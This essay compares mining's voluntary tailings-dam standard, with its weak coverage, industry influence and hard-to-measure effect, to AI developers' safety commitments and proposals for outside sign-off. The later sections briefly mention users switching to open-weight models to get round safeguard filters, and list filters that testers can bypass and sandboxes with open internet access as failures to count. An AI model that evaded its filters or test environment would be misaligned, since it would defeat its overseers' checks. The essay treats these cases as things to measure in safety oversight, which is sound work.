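The two South African failures show that a voluntary standard leaves some dams uncovered. At Jagersfontein, the builders had only conceptual designs and no registered engineer to supervise construction. The owner also had warnings of instability, according to SAnews' *Jagersfontein Tailings Dam owner "ignored structural instability warning"*. An engineer of record with even modest authority would have had several reasons to object.

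The government released these findings to the community in November 2025 (South African Government, *Deputy Ministers David Mahlobo and Sello Seitlholo release the Technical Investigation Report*, 2025). By then, more than three years after the collapse, the dam at Dikwena was probably already in use. Alastair Bovim, who runs a dam-monitoring company, believes it started operating in 2024 (Eos, 2026). If so, it was a new dam, begun well after the industry published its standard.

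On 13 August 2026, a wall of one compartment gave way at the Dikwena mine's tailings dam, releasing almost everything behind it. A railway embankment and some earth banks kept the slurry off a main road, according to SAnews' *Government probes tailings storage facility failure at Samancor’s Dikwena mine* (2026). Inspectors found that the dam had been seeping persistently and that the failure was "reasonably foreseeable". The dam was apparently not registered with the water department, Stoddard (2026) reports in *Slimes dam collapse raises safety and transparency issues anew*. The operator, One Chrome, did not seem to have a website. Samancor, which owned the land, accepted responsibility for the clean-up.

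A senior mining executive told Stoddard that they knew of no catastrophic failure at an operation that followed South Africa's own tailings standards, which date from 1998. This may be true, but it is hard to test because investigators almost always find some departure from the rules after a dam collapses, and anyone can then say that the operator was not following them. A fair test would require an auditor to record which dams conform before any of them fails. The institute's certificates could eventually provide that record.

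### Ten expected, five observed

An invented example shows why the record cannot settle the matter yet. Suppose the world normally has two catastrophic dam failures a year, or ten in five years. If failures happen independently, the chance of exactly *k* of them when *m* are expected is

e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

Adding up the chances for zero to five failures gives the last column below.

| What the standard does | Expected failures in five years | Chance of five or fewer |
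|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7% |
| Prevents a quarter of failures | 7.5 | 24% |
| Prevents half | 5 | 62% |

Five years with few failures would be encouraging, but there would be about a one in fourteen chance of that even if the standard had no effect. If the standard prevented half of all failures, which would be a major success, there would still be a 38% chance of six or more over the same period, leaving its effect in doubt.

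Partial coverage makes the test much weaker. Suppose ICMM's members would normally have one of those ten failures. If the standard made their dams perfectly safe, the expected world total would fall only from ten to nine, and nobody could distinguish that from luck. Counting failures at members' dams alone is a better test, but those dams would have a 37% chance of going five years without a failure even if the standard had no effect. The chance of a failure-free run would fall to 5% only after about 15 years, and by then many of the dams, and most of the people responsible for them, would have changed.

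### Who shaped the rules

Andrew Hopkins and Deanna Kemp, two of the standard's severest critics, served on the seven-member expert panel that helped write it. A year later they published a book about the experience, *Credibility Crisis* (Hopkins and Kemp, 2021), which describes the standard as a step change that still falls short. According to a summary by Kemp's research centre, they think the industry "largely got what it wanted" in the drafting. In his review of the book, also titled *Credibility Crisis*, Emerman suggests analysing the standard as a kind of accident, because something must have gone wrong if the people who wrote it cannot defend it in public.

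ICMM had unusual power over the standard for an organisation whose members would have to follow it, because it was one of the review's three conveners and the review needed its endorsement. In December 2019 it wrote to the review's chair that "very substantive core issues" stood in the way of endorsement (ICMM, 2019). It objected that many requirements, especially those on human rights and the environment, had little to do with keeping dams standing, and it feared they would draw scarce experts away from the most dangerous dams.

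The draft standard would have required the operator of an old dam that could not be upgraded to reduce the consequences of a failure "to the greatest extent possible". ICMM returned the draft with wording that instead required the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, and the final standard uses that test. The final standard also dropped the presumption that every dam should be classified as Extreme, which ICMM had also sought.

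This is good evidence that the industry got several things it asked for, but not that pressure alone was the reason. Independent specialists such as Bjelkevik also opposed the Extreme presumption, for sensible reasons. ICMM did not get everything it wanted, since the final text still requires operators to engage with affected communities throughout a dam's life. The panel also had a legitimate, if uncomfortable, reason to compromise, because a stricter standard would have protected nobody if the large companies refused to adopt it.

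Other critics thought the result too weak to matter. David Chambers, a geophysicist who advises community groups, called the accountable executive a "sacrificial lamb" whom a company could blame after a disaster, according to Claims Journal's *Global Tailings Dam Standards Fall Short of Changes Sought by Civil Society* (2020). The industry replies that the role has changed how companies work. *Re-imagining tailings*, by ICMM staff Cartwright, Chavez Matus and colleagues, describes board-level oversight, independent review and stronger technical roles across the membership, and reports that members already see clearer decisions. The staff have an obvious interest in saying so, and they offer case studies rather than failure rates. But Hopkins, who has no such interest, expects a noticeable fall in failures once companies have fully applied the standard.

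### Six signatories and everybody else

Limited coverage is in some ways a smaller problem for AI than for mining. Thousands of companies can build a tailings dam, but only a few can afford to train a frontier model, and most of those signed the White House accord. A commitment by six AI companies therefore covers far more of the immediate danger than one by six mining companies would.

The gap is still serious. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did France's Mistral or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run. These models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, but they improve every few months, and a user refused by a signatory's filters can switch to them for free. A mining company, by contrast, cannot quickly move large volumes of tailings to a less strictly managed dam.

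Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1% chance that a signatory's model contributes to a catastrophe and a 1% chance that somebody else's does. If outside sign-off cut the signatories' risk by 90%, the total would fall from 2% to 1.1%. But if half of the catastrophes avoided this way happened anyway with an open-weight model, the total would be about 1.55%. Sign-off would still be worth having, but its benefit would be about half what its supporters might claim.

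An obscure company operated the Dikwena dam, but the minerals department addressed its orders to the landowner, Samancor, which was much easier to find. This suggests that AI regulators could work through the companies that rent out computers. A small AI developer will usually rent from a large cloud company, and a law could require that company to know which customers are training or serving very capable models. The comparison is limited because the unregistered dam was visible in satellite images, and a training run would not be. There is also no cloud company to regulate when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

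### Measuring sign-off before a catastrophe

On the same figures, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if sign-off had no effect and 95% if it reduced the yearly risk to 1.1%. A clean record would therefore provide almost no evidence that sign-off works.

The mining industry's reported safety record has depended on which deaths are counted. In *Mining industry fatality statistics*, Hopkins (2023) examined ICMM's claim that deaths at its members' mines were falling. The claim depended on leaving out Brumadinho as an exceptional event. With it included, deaths rose from 360 in the first five years of the data to 459 in the last five. The figures never included Fundão's victims because Samarco was not a member, although BHP, which owned half of it, was. AI developers will face the same choices. For example, signatories need to decide in advance whether to count an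 attack on a hospital if the attacker was helped by a customer's adapted version of a signatory's model.

Hopkins recommends counting precursors, the smaller events that tend to come before a disaster. Air traffic controllers, for example, record every time two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, even if they were never in danger of colliding. For dams, he cites an estimate of about 35 minor failures a year, which is enough to show a trend. He suggests also counting events such as water flowing over a dam or movement of its wall.

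Brumadinho fits this proposal poorly because the dam's instruments showed no clear movement before the collapse. Hopkins's other suggestion, to count failures of critical controls, would have worked better there. A dam whose factor of safety is below the required minimum has a failed control, even if nothing has moved. For AI, this is a reason to count visible misbehavior by models and also safeguards that do not work as described, such as a filter that testers can bypass or a test environment with an open internet connection.

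Incident reports alone would be a poor way to count problems, because the number can rise when a developer monitors more closely, which makes the developer appear less safe, or fall when people stop reporting. Evaluators could avoid this by doing the same amount of checking every year, much as the researchers in Gujarat sent engineers back to a random sample of factories.

Evaluators of AI sign-off should check the signed statements themselves. Suppose a second team retests 50 randomly chosen statements each year and finds 10 wrong in the first year and 3 in the second. If the signers had not improved, there would be only about a 4% chance of so large a fall. After two years, that would be better evidence than the mining industry is likely to get from counting dam failures for ten. It would show that the signatures had become more reliable, but not that catastrophes had become less likely.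 The second team would have to keep its methods and strictness constant. A public body should draw the sample, because a developer would choose the statements it was surest of.
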